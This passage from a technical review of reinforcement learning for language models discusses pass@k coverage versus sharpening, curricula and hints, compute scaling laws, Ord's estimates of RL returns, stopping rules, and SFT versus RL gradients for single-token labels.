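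Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue the opposite in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. In their experiments, a model that already knows the separate functions learns through RL to apply one to the result of another. They report that this carried over to a second task on which the model had done no RL with combined problems, as long as it already had that task's basic skills. Next-token training on the same data produced neither effect. A summary posted with the paper adds that the gap in pass@k can shrink on easy problems but widens greatly on hard ones. If so, a benchmark full of easy problems could miss the gain.

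*Select and Improve* acknowledges the conflict but doesn't resolve it. The results may differ because Yuan and colleagues' starting model occasionally chained functions without being taught to, while the other model practically never did. RL can raise $q$ from 1% to 50%, but it can't reinforce a chain that no rollout contains. Counting how often each starting model attempts a chain would test this explanation.

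A team can avoid much of the uncertainty by training directly on combined problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two existing problems so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 69.4% of three-problem chains, compared with 40.3% after RL on the original problems. A 30-billion-parameter model solved 78.4%, compared with 58.5%.

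These gains may come from higher accuracy on each part rather than from a better ability to combine them. If success on a chain is the product of success on its three parts, a rise in accuracy per part from 74% to 89% would explain the 4B model's result. The method works either way, and practice on combined tasks seems to help with the separate skills too. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found such a transfer, and warns that practice on separate skills may not be enough for tasks that combine them. It recommends training on multi-step problems whose results a program can check.

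### Problems at the edge of what the model can do

Combined problems help only if they are the right length. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) measured this with 100-million-parameter models trained from scratch. The problems were arithmetic stories about subjects such as the animals in several zoos, and more operations made a problem harder. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The base model sometimes solved problems with 11 to 14 operations and almost never solved those with 15 to 20.

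Zhang and colleagues then ran GRPO on 200,000 samples from one of four ranges of difficulty and measured coverage as pass@128. An answer counted only if every reasoning step was right, so lucky guesses could not raise the score. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL improved accuracy but never coverage, whichever range was used for training. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised coverage on harder problems, including those with 15 to 20. The largest gain in pass@128 was 42%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that RL adds ability when pretraining has left room for improvement and the training problems are difficult but still within the model's reach, at its "edge of competence".

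This could explain why Yue and colleagues found no gain in coverage. The base models had already learned much of the mathematics and programming well, and training on GSM8K and MATH problems gave them little practice at the level of the AIME problems that remained unsolved. The explanation also fits the rise in coverage on BoxNet, where the base model had solved only a third of the questions. But a model trained only on problems with up to ten operations has an unusually clear limit to its ability. A model trained on the web may easily solve a 20-step problem and fail a three-step one, so the number of operations is a poor guide to its limit.

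RL may have only taught these small models to write for longer than any solution in their pretraining data. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) tries to distinguish longer answers from real combination of skills. It uses Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and records the structure of each solution. Models trained with RL could handle more numbers than in training and solution structures they had not seen, which suggests that they reused partial solutions.

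Two problems with the same number of steps can still differ a lot in difficulty because of their structure. The models learned balanced expressions such as (8 × 3) + (6 − 2) before deep, lopsided ones, and stayed unreliable on lopsided ones with most of the operations on the right, such as 8 × (3 + (6 ÷ 2)). This may be because a model that writes from left to right has to write the 8 before it has worked out the rest.

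RL also needed some relevant examples in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues moved the same arithmetic into a different kind of story and varied the share of pretraining data that used it. When that share was zero or 0.1%, RL failed to transfer the skill to the new stories. When it was 1%, all of it two-operation examples, RL extended the skill to problems with 20 operations. Further next-token training on problems near the edge of the model's ability, followed by RL, beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems for the same total compute.

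They advise choosing problems that the model usually fails on the first attempt but solves within $k$ attempts, and sorting the problems again as the model improves. Developers can do this with a real model and real problems because it requires sampling answers but no knowledge of the pretraining data.

### Hints and worked examples

Sorting doesn't help with problems that the model never solves. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) add a small amount of training on a teacher model's solutions. In each round, they sample up to 256 answers per problem and sort the problems by how many attempts the model needs to solve them. They then pick 20 to 43 problems near the limit of what the model can solve, some just inside it and some just outside. The teacher writes solutions to these problems, and the model trains on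 the solutions briefly with SFT. It then trains with GRPO on a range of problems that includes enough solvable ones to provide rewards. The published models went through three rounds.

These are the average pass@256 scores over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500:

| Starting model | Before training | After ordinary RL | After the curriculum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6% | 48.6% | 64.6% |
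| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1% | 66.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 56.6% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0% | 34.0% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0% | 36.9% | 40.8% |

Across the five models, the curriculum raised coverage by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. The benchmarks and the number of attempts are close to those Yue and colleagues used, so an easier test doesn't explain the difference. The training did change, because it now included solutions from outside the model. The teacher was told to check its work halfway through and consider another method, so the model could have learned a useful way of working from even a few dozen solutions. Training another copy of the model on the teacher's solutions without RL would show how much RL contributed.

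The starting scores are also suspiciously low. Qwen3-8B solved no AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt in this paper, while the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model in the token-swapping experiments got 20%. A tight length limit or a poor prompt could have hidden some of the model's ability, and the curriculum may have partly restored it. Some first-attempt scores also differ between the paper's tables, so the pass@256 results are more reliable.

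Hints can also go into the prompt instead of the training answers. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) put two worked examples before half the training questions at the start of the run, then steadily lowered that share to zero, so that by the end the model had to succeed without help.

The clearest result came from Q, a programming language that is rare in public code. The starting model had seen Q in pretraining but solved none of the test problems, and only 0.4% when given worked examples in the prompt. Ordinary GRPO reached 5.0%, and GRPO with fading examples reached 26.3%. Ordinary GRPO mostly taught the model to write valid Q, which it did 89% of the time, but not to solve the problems. Both runs gave partial credit for passing some of a problem's tests, so the model could earn rewards before it had a complete solution.

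The examples have to suit the task. With GRPO, they raised scores by 1.3 to 22.3 points on all five of the paper's puzzle tasks for both a Qwen and a Llama model. With RLOO, a different RL algorithm, accuracy fell from 8.7% to 1.7% on a matrix task, and performance on a pattern-finding task also fell slightly.

*Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a model from an earlier RL run to provide hints. In one of every 16 rollouts, the earlier model replaces a token when the current model assigns high probability to a choice that the earlier model rates very unlikely. Training uses that rollout only if the final answer is right, and the hints stop after 60 steps. The paper reports faster progress and higher scores than a standard RL recipe. The method still requires a better model from an earlier run, and training that model adds to the cost.

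### Longer answers and longer training

A model can also try a problem several times within a single answer. Suppose it solves a problem 10% of the time per try and can always tell whether it has succeeded. If it writes up to eight tries in one answer and stops at the first right one, its success rate rises to 57%. If it wrongly accepts one bad solution in ten, the rate is still about 43%. Setlur and Kumar describe this as chaining skills the base model already has, such as generating, checking and revising a solution. The base model may rarely write eight tries in a row, but RL can reinforce longer chains because they succeed more often.

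Setlur and Kumar argue that response limits below about 8,000 tokens, narrow training sets and right-or-wrong rewards encourage sharpening, because the easiest way to get more reward is to repeat an approach that already works. In their earlier experiments on 12,000 MATH problems, right-or-wrong rewards rarely led a model to solve problems that the starting model had failed 256 times, while rewards for progress during the solution worked better.

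Longer answers can't fully explain when coverage rises. Cheng and colleagues allowed answers of up to 16,384 tokens and still saw little clear change in coverage on mathematics. A second try is more trustworthy than the first only if checking an answer is easier than solving the problem.

*ProRL*, by Liu and colleagues, is the best-known case for longer training. Cai and colleagues cite it as evidence that long, carefully controlled RL can expand the set of problems a model can solve. The 16-step example shows how this could happen. If practice on other problems raises success per step from 60% to 70%, the share of groups with a right answer grows more than tenfold, so a problem that contributed nothing at the start can become useful later, after a short run would have ended.

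But extra steps don't guarantee this. In Yue and colleagues' 450-step run on 2,000 problems, coverage fell as training continued. A long run needs enough problems from which the model can learn something the harder ones require, and a small, uniform set will run out of them. How much longer to train also depends on the available compute, because many of the added rollouts may still fail.

Drawing more rollouts per question is another possible remedy, but it made little difference to final performance in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026), which compared 5 rollouts with 64 on grade-school problems. With 64, the model learned more from each question but used more compute. The hard questions in that study were ones the model solved at most 8 times in 64, so the result may not apply to problems with a success rate of one in 5,000.

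### Does SFT cause the sharpening?

Bansal and colleagues mainly studied when RL should start. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved checkpoints along the way. From each checkpoint, they ran RL directly, SFT on one solution per problem, and SFT followed by RL on the same problems.

After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, direct RL matched SFT followed by RL. It raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When SFT came first, as is standard, SFT raised pass@32 a great deal and RL then lowered it slightly. Bansal and colleagues conclude that sharpening comes from running SFT first, because the model has already seen solutions to the questions used in RL.

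The conclusion goes further than the evidence. Direct RL and SFT followed by RL ended with about the same pass@32. RL after SFT looks like sharpening partly because SFT had already produced most of the gain, so RL started from a higher baseline. The tests also stopped at 32 attempts, and many of the curves in earlier studies crossed only at higher numbers of attempts.

SFT can't be the only cause either, because coverage often fell in Yue and colleagues' mathematics runs, which started from models that had only been pretrained. Those models already solved most of the test problems within a few hundred attempts, while Bansal and colleagues' earliest checkpoints could barely do grade-school arithmetic. How much room a model has to improve may matter more than whether SFT came first.

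On harder problems, the gain from RL again depended heavily on pretraining. On MATH, direct RL did worse than SFT followed by RL. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining made the gain from RL much larger. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the original text scored higher before and after RL, but RL improved it no more than it improved the small model.

A team that wants coverage may be able to combine RL and SFT instead of running one before the other. Bansal and colleagues also averaged an RL update and an SFT update at every step. Among the methods that used one solution per problem, averaging gave the best pass@32 at every checkpoint and preserved the model's other abilities, although pass@1 was lower than with RL or SFT alone.

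### Signs that a run is failing

Entropy, used earlier to measure the information in a reward, also measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are. The closer it is to zero, the more the probability is concentrated on a single token. As entropy falls, rollouts become more alike, so if one fails, the others in its group are more likely to fail the same way.

| Warning sign | How to check | A harmless explanation |
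| --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy keeps falling and answers get shorter | Average both over the same prompts throughout the run | The model is dropping approaches that don't work |
| The share of groups with no right answer stays high | Count it on a fixed set of hard problems | Some of the reference answers are wrong |
| Accuracy rises but large-$k$ coverage stays flat or falls | Measure pass@128 or pass@256 on held-out problems at several checkpoints | The base model already solved nearly all of them |
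| Training reward rises but held-out accuracy doesn't | Score final answers separately from format | The held-out problems are much harder |

Falling entropy alone is a weak sign of trouble, since it also dropped quickly in Wang and colleagues' runs while the models were learning to solve longer problems. It is more worrying when coverage is flat and the share of failed groups stays steady, because the model's outputs are then becoming less varied without the model solving any new problems.

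The training reward can also hide a failure. Bansal and colleagues ran RL twice from the same early checkpoint, changing only the random seed. The two reward curves looked nearly identical, but one run improved greatly on GSM8K, while the other barely improved at $k=1$ and got worse at $k=32$. The failed run's validation reward reached only 10%, all of it for correct formatting. Their main results for the early checkpoints use the successful seeds, so a team training from such a checkpoint will probably need more than one run.

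If a model keeps failing the same problems, more steps on the same data probably won't help. Before Cai and colleagues' curriculum, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed to solve 113 of its 1,948 training problems in 256 attempts each. That number fell to 41 after one round, then rose to 43 and 45 over the next two. Once the number stops falling, it makes sense to check the remaining problems by hand, remove any with a wrong answer key, and give the model shorter versions or worked solutions for the rest.

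## Budgeting compute: how returns change as training continues

A model can still be learning to solve new problems when further training stops being worth the compute. In Patel's May 2025 interview, Sholto Douglas roughly described how the returns change. Older RL agents improved little at first, often for a long time, then sharply once they found easy rewards, and they kept improving as they mastered their game. Language models mostly skip the slow start. Douglas said they gain quickly at first from formatting and backtracking, and then improve more slowly through ordinary learning.

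If he is right, a short run is enough to get the gains that take little compute, and a long run is worthwhile only if the slower learning improves the model enough. Experiments can measure how much each phase contributes.

### What one training example can do

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* isolates the early phase of training by using a single problem. Each batch consisted of 128 copies of the problem, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered each copy eight times, making 1,024 attempts per step. Its score on MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached after training on 1,209 problems.

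The model can hardly have learned much mathematics from one problem. Another training problem that worked well was to find the speed of the wind on a sail, which comes down to the cube root of 2,048, about 12.70. Before any RL, the model already answered 12.7 in 58% of 128 attempts. Training helped even though the answer key had a slightly wrong value, 12.8. One control used no reward and only pushed the model towards more varied output, but its MATH500 score still rose by 27.4 points, nearly three quarters of the gain from the full method.

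All this fits Douglas's account of the early phase, but the slower phase also brought substantial gains. Accuracy on the single training problem approached 100% before step 100, but test scores kept rising afterward. With the sail problem, the average over six mathematics benchmarks rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. With the problem that produced the headline result, it rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000, more than half of the total 18.1-point gain.

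A solved problem can still produce a gradient because the model occasionally gets it wrong. At 99% accuracy, about ten of the 128 groups of eight answers would contain at least one wrong answer. Late in training, the model's reasoning on the practice problem became multilingual gibberish mixed with correct working, but its answers to test problems stayed readable and accurate.

Training accuracy is therefore a poor guide to when to stop. Relying on it can also lead to training for too long. In the run on 1,209 problems, training accuracy still hadn't levelled off after 2,000 steps, but test scores had improved little since step 1,000.

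Longer runs on ordinary datasets also improve quickly at first. In Yue and colleagues' 450-step run, the first third of the steps produced about 82% of the gain in accuracy. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a rapid, almost linear rise over roughly the first 1,000 steps. The model had already undergone SFT on reasoning traces and had presumably learned the format, so formatting is unlikely to explain all of that rise.

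### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues wanted to predict the rest of a run from its beginning, as developers already do in pretraining. Their study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU running for an hour). In most experiments, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 more and, every 100 steps, sampled 16 answers to each. After the initial rise, the average score $R$ followed a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, in the compute $C$:

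$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting score and $A$ is the ceiling, the score the run would approach with unlimited compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the score climbs.

Take a run with $R_0$ = 0.30, $A$ = 0.60, $B$ = 1 and $C_{\text{mid}}$ = 1,000 GPU-hours:

| GPU-hours | Score | Points gained since the row above | Points per 1,000 extra GPU-hours |
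| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 32.7% | 2.7 (since the start) | 27 |
| 1,000 | 45.0% | 12.3 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 57.3% | 12.3 | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | 59.7% | 2.4 | 0.03 |

On a chart with a logarithmic compute axis, this run looks slow, then fast, then slow again. Per GPU-hour, its returns only ever fall, and the first 100 hours are the best value of all. So the flat left end of such a chart is not the flat start that Douglas described in older agents. (When $B$ is above 1, returns per hour do rise briefly before they fall.)

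The equation applies to a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems. A ceiling of 60% is the limit for that model, recipe and data, and training on a different set of problems may give a different ceiling.

### Raising the ceiling or reaching it sooner

Some changes to a run raise $A$. Others only change $B$ or $C_{\text{mid}}$, so the run reaches much the same score with less compute. A short comparison can easily confuse the two, as some of Khatri and colleagues' fitted values show:

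| Run | GPU-hours to half the gain | Fitted ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8B model, standard settings | 2,542 | 61.0% |
| Answers of up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 11,272 | 64.5% |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 10,909 | 64.5% |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 4,242 | 71.0% |

The fitted curves put the standard run at 70% of its total gain after 4,000 GPU-hours, and the run with longer answers at only 12%. A team that compared the two runs at that point would choose the shorter answer limit and end up with the lower ceiling.

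Using higher numerical precision in the final layer raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%, a surprisingly large effect. Precision matters because the software that generates answers and the software that updates the model compute slightly different token probabilities, and RL is sensitive to the mismatch. Replacing the clipped loss of DAPO, the GRPO variant from the first section, with CISPO also raised the ceiling. CISPO keeps every token's gradient and caps its weight.

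By contrast, three ways of normalising advantages, including GRPO's division by the standard deviation, performed about equally well. Letting the GPUs that generate responses continue with updated parameters, instead of waiting for each round of training to finish, mostly saved time.

The two kinds of change are less distinct than this suggests. Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed one choice at a time. Nearly all the resulting ceilings were within their two-point margin of error. Returning to DAPO's loss now mainly slowed the run, lowering $B$ from 2.01 to 1.77, and returning to the lower precision made little difference to the 8B model. A change that raises the ceiling of a flawed recipe may do very little for a good one. When a run levels off surprisingly early, it makes sense to look for numerical faults and overly short answer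 limits before concluding that the model has learned all it can.

### Why an early fit can't locate the plateau

When $C$ is much smaller than $C_{\text{mid}}$, the sigmoid is approximately

$$R(C) \approx R_0 + (A-R_0)\left(\frac{C}{C_{\text{mid}}}\right)^B.$$

Early scores therefore reveal only the ratio $(A-R_0)/C_{\text{mid}}^B$. A high ceiling with a late midpoint gives the same ratio as a low ceiling with an early one. Compare the run above with one that has a ceiling of 90% and a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours:

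| GPU-hours | Ceiling of 60% | Ceiling of 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 31.4% | 31.5% |
| 200 | 35.0% | 35.5% |
| 1,000 | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| 10,000 | 57.3% | 80.0% |

At 200 hours the curves are half a point apart. A test of 500 questions with one answer each has a standard error of about two points, so it could not detect that difference.

The middle of the curve has a similar problem. Near the midpoint, the score rises almost in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, with a slope of $(A-R_0)B/4$ per unit of $\ln C$. A gentle climb to a high ceiling can have the same slope as a steep climb to a low one. Several groups simply fit the straight line, known as the log-linear law:

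$$R(C) = R_{\text{ref}} + b \log_{10}(C/C_{\text{ref}}).$$

Each tenfold increase in compute then adds $b$ to the score. This can't continue forever, since no score can exceed 100%, but it may hold for a whole run that ends early enough.

Cheng and colleagues tested both laws on their Qwen runs. They fitted the curves to the first 200 steps, where the two were often nearly indistinguishable, then trained to step 350, almost doubling the compute. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the log-linear prediction. The run that included programming levelled off, so the sigmoid predicted it better and the log-linear law increasingly overestimated the later scores. Over this range, predictions were reliable for mathematics benchmarks but much less reliable for programming and planning.

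They also prove that both laws approximate a simple version of their strategy-selection model. The proof assumes one training problem and covers only a limited stretch of training. For the error to stay below 1%, the probability of choosing a valid strategy can change by at most about 30 percentage points over that stretch. Because both laws approximate the same model, it makes sense that both curves fit so well, but a good fit is therefore weak evidence of where the plateau is.

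Khatri and colleagues predicted well where their training curves would end, but they did so after the curves had begun to flatten. They fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run and predicted a ceiling of 64.5%. The run continued to 100,000 hours and levelled off near 65%. According to the fitted curve, it had already made about 93% of its total gain by hour 50,000. In the shorter runs, which they fitted up to 8,000 hours and extended to 16,000, the standard recipe had made about 90% of its gain by hour 8,000. Predicting the ceiling from a tenth of the data would be much harder.

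The predicted ceiling also depends on the choice of formula. On the same run, a power law fitted from 1,500 to 50,000 hours predicted a ceiling of 100%, and one fitted from 5,000 to 50,000 hours predicted 74%. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) fitted a power law to the error rate of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The fit explained more than 99% of the variation and predicted the later part of the runs well. But the formula's only ceiling is a perfect score, so it can't be used to estimate a lower one.

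*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) fits the sigmoid to results from a theorem-proving system. Randomly dropping half the data points changes the fitted ceiling by 1.1%. The paper still calls true ceilings unobservable and sensibly uses the fitted value only to supplement the results of long runs. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a limitation outside language models, in the game Craftax. The fitted laws were accurate, but no single log-linear law described the best use of compute throughout training.

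### What more pretraining does for RL

A better base model can change the whole curve. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured this in chess, where it was practical to vary both pretraining and RL. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and ran GRPO on puzzles, rewarding a model only if every move was right. The RL comparisons covered 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, with models of up to 680 million parameters.

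Their fitted law has two parts:

$$R = f(L_{\text{pt}}) + g(N,T)\,(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first part, $f$, gives the score at a reference amount of RL compute and depends on the pretraining loss $L_{\text{pt}}$. The second, $g$, is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute and depends on the number of parameters $N$ and pretraining tokens $T$. Models with lower pretraining loss tended to score higher after RL (rank correlation up to 0.99). Models pretrained on more tokens also tended to gain more from each increase in RL compute (correlation 0.84 with the logarithm of the token count).

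Shen and colleagues found that the best share of a fixed compute budget to give RL grows with the size of the budget. For the 20-million-parameter model, it rose from 5% to 32%. Their fitted law predicts about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model and 28% for a 680-million-parameter model. When the budget is small, starting RL early doesn't make up for a weak base model.

Those shares are for the puzzle score on the first attempt. With 16 attempts, extra RL barely helped the larger models, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute. This may be because, on hard puzzles, RL sometimes promoted a correct move that had started with a probability below 5%, but also strengthened wrong moves that the model already favoured.

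The 28% share is not a reliable figure for planning a large language model's training. It comes from small models with a vocabulary of 81 tokens, and it counts arithmetic operations, which RL and pretraining convert to GPU-hours at different rates. The general pattern may carry over, though. Shen and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model mostly on mathematical text and ran RL from checkpoints taken after 10 to 200 billion tokens. Later checkpoints again reached higher scores and improved faster, but the researchers did not repeat the search for the best split.

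Khatri and colleagues' larger model fits the same pattern, since it passed the 8B model's result with a sixth of the RL compute. But Tan and colleagues found that the gain in learning efficiency from added size shrinks beyond 32 billion parameters, and that their 32B model was at first ahead of the 72B one for the same compute.

### RL's share of the bill

Early reasoning models used little compute for RL compared with pretraining. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. In the 2025 interview, Patel asked why developers were spending around $1 million on RL when a base model cost hundreds of millions. Douglas compared the decision to timing a spacecraft launch, where a ship that leaves later can arrive first if engines are improving quickly. Developers wanted to get the algorithm right before paying for a large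 run. OpenAI then used about ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1.

Suppose RL uses $r$ times as much compute as pretraining. Ten times more RL then multiplies the total training bill by $(1+10r)/(1+r)$:

| RL compute relative to pretraining | Effect of ten times more RL on the total |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.09 times |
| 3.75% | 1.33 times |
| 10% | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 5.5 times |

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Ord points to a chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 that suggests the model's RL compute had already reached the level of its pretraining compute. He thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. RL's early gains took little compute compared with pretraining, but once RL reaches this level, further gains no longer do.

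### Ord's estimate of the returns

Ord's main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1. On a mathematics competition, letting the model use 100 times more compute while answering raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more compute for RL raised it from about 33% to 66%. The gain from RL was roughly half as large, so Ord estimates that raising the score from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more RL compute.

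A later chart of o1 and o3 is consistent with this, showing a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute. Ord also compares the two models at different answer lengths. o3, trained with ten times as much RL, did about as well as o1 did when o1 used three times as many tokens. He found a similar gap between o3 and GPT-5, but he had to infer how much RL GPT-5 had received.

He then estimates how much more RL compute would match one step between GPT generations. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Two earlier studies suggest that 1,000 times more compute at answering time helps about as much. He doubles the number of tenfold increases, from three to six, which gives 1,000,000 times more compute for RL. This estimate combines several rough ones, so it is far less certain than the slopes.

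Ord connects the poor returns to how few bits each rollout supplies, but that can't be the whole explanation. If RL always needed 10,000 times more compute than pretraining to learn the same thing, its curve on a logarithmic compute axis would shift right but keep the same slope. A shallower slope requires the information per unit of compute to keep falling during training, which could happen if answers keep getting longer.

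He also separates the effect of RL itself from the effect of longer reasoning. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the earlier Claude model it was probably built on, and found that RL brought a modest improvement when both used the same number of tokens. Most of the gain came from reasoning that was about 30 times longer, which RL had made useful. A developer pays for RL once but pays for longer reasoning on every question, so most of the improvement in a score after RL may come from spending more on each answer. A team can measure how much by comparing the models before and after RL at the same average number of tokens per answer.

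### The replies to Ord

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that much of RL's benefit comes through longer answers, but adds that RL also lets models do tasks they previously couldn't do with any amount of thinking.

Another objection in the reply is that Ord based the 10,000-fold figure on slopes read from a few points on charts whose details are not public. A better algorithm can also change the slope. Epoch AI notes that ScaleRL's slope was more than twice that of the GRPO recipe in Khatri and colleagues' comparison. This is a fair objection, but a steep slope doesn't guarantee a large total gain. With its fitted $B$ of 1.92, ScaleRL goes from 10% to 90% of its total gain with a roughly tenfold increase in compute, and further compute adds little.

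The cost per question also falls over time. Epoch AI reports that scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. After accounting for token prices, the cost fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch roughly estimates that costs fall 5 to 10 times a year overall, but cautions that small distilled models may do better on benchmarks than in real use. These falling costs weaken Ord's claim that the costs will persist, but they don't affect how much more a model learns from extra RL.

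The remaining disagreement is largely about the tasks. An RL environment consists of a task, the tools and files it needs, and a checker. Some people expected a jump in capabilities once developers replaced poor environments with good ones. A 2025 post, *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, replies that better environments had already driven much of the recent progress. If so, developers would need further improvements just to keep the trend going.

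That argument applies to the whole industry, but for a single run, better tasks can still be the best use of money. The post's rough guess is that RL on one hard software task takes 100 to 1,000 rollouts at $0.10 to $1 each, or $10 to $1,000 in compute. The post also suggests that spending a similar amount on building the task could be reasonable. On these figures, a team that spends $500 on compute for a task and $5 on writing and checking it is probably spending too little on the task itself.

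### When to stop

A team can track returns by scoring the model each time its total RL compute doubles. It needs scores on both held-out problems like the training ones and the outside tasks that matter to the product, because gains on the first may not carry over to the second. Khatri and colleagues saw small-batch runs stop improving on outside benchmarks while their held-out scores kept rising. Tan and colleagues' mathematics training brought little improvement in code or science and made larger models worse at a logic puzzle.

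Once each doubling clearly brings less than the one before, the sigmoid gives a simple estimate of what is left. If the last doubling added $g$ points, then

$$\text{points still to gain} \approx \frac{g}{2^B-1}.$$

With $B$ = 1, the total remaining gain from further training is about as large as the gain from the last doubling of compute. With $B$ = 1.9, it is a little over a third as large. It makes sense to stop if the entire remaining gain would not justify the compute for the next doubling. If the gain per doubling is not yet shrinking, the plateau is unknown, and it is safer to commit to one doubling at a time than to a long run based on a fitted estimate of the plateau.

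A plateau may be due to the length limit rather than the model, so it is worth first checking how many answers hit that limit. In Khatri and colleagues' runs, cutting off 10% to 15% of answers usually destabilised training.

The tasks need changing when every rollout is correct in most groups, or when scores rise on held-out problems but not on outside tests. The new problems have to be harder or different in kind. A small set doesn't need replacing just because the model has seen it before. Tan and colleagues repeated problems 25 times with no significant loss of performance, though 100 repetitions led to overfitting.

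It makes sense to return to pretraining when most groups contain only wrong answers, easier versions and worked solutions haven't helped, and the starting model rarely succeeds even in hundreds of attempts. This may mean more next-token training on relevant text. A team without the budget for that can run a short RL trial on a stronger base model, and switch if the new model passes the old one's plateau with less compute than another doubling would have used.

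## Using reinforcement learning for answers of a single token

Many useful tasks need only a short answer. A company may want a model to read a support message and output one label, such as "refund", "delivery" or "fault", and its staff may have already labelled thousands of messages. SFT and RL can both train on those labels, and with a one-token answer we can compare their gradients exactly.

### The SFT gradient, scaled down

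Let $y^*$ be the right label for message $x$, and let $p = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives it. SFT raises $\log p$, so its gradient is $\nabla \log p$. RL gives a reward of 1 for the right label and 0 for any other, so the expected reward is simply $p$:

$$J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) = p, \qquad \nabla J = \nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p.$$

The expected RL gradient is therefore the SFT gradient multiplied by $p$. Both gradients point in the same direction, but if the model gives the right label a probability of 1%, the RL gradient is 100 times smaller.

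That is the average over unlimited samples. A real run draws only a few, and when the model has a 1% chance of producing the right label, most groups of eight samples don't contain it. Sampling is also unnecessary here, because a developer who knows the right label can read its probability from the model's output and differentiate it directly.

### Hard examples in a batch

If $p$ were the same for every example, a higher learning rate would make up the difference. But $p$ varies, so RL also changes which examples the model learns from. The table shows how strongly each method raises the right label's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability.

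| Probability of the right label | SFT: $1-p$ | Plain RL: $p(1-p)$ | GRPO: $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.099 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.099 |

SFT updates the model 99 times more strongly on an example it gets right 1% of the time than on one it gets right 99% of the time. Plain RL updates it equally on these two examples and most strongly on those it gets right about half the time. Its update at 1% is a 25th of its update at 50%. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which raises that fraction to a fifth, but the updates at 1% and 99% remain equal.

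The GRPO column assumes a very large group. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) derives the effect for any group size. For groups of eight, its formula gives the 1% example a push of 0.026, about 38 times weaker than SFT's.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing by the group's mean reward instead, which brings RL closer to SFT as the group grows. At $p$ = 1%, this multiplies the plain RL gradient by about 7 with eight samples and by about 99 with 500. SFT gets the full factor of 100 without sampling.

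The paper also tested the difference on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, using an image classifier instead of a language model. With plain RL, the average probability of the right class was still below 0.3% after 1,500 steps, while supervised training improved steadily. Dividing by the mean reward came close to supervised training when each image had enough samples. This is an extreme case, because an untrained classifier gives the right class a probability of about 0.1%, whereas a pretrained language model usually starts far higher on a task with five or ten labels.

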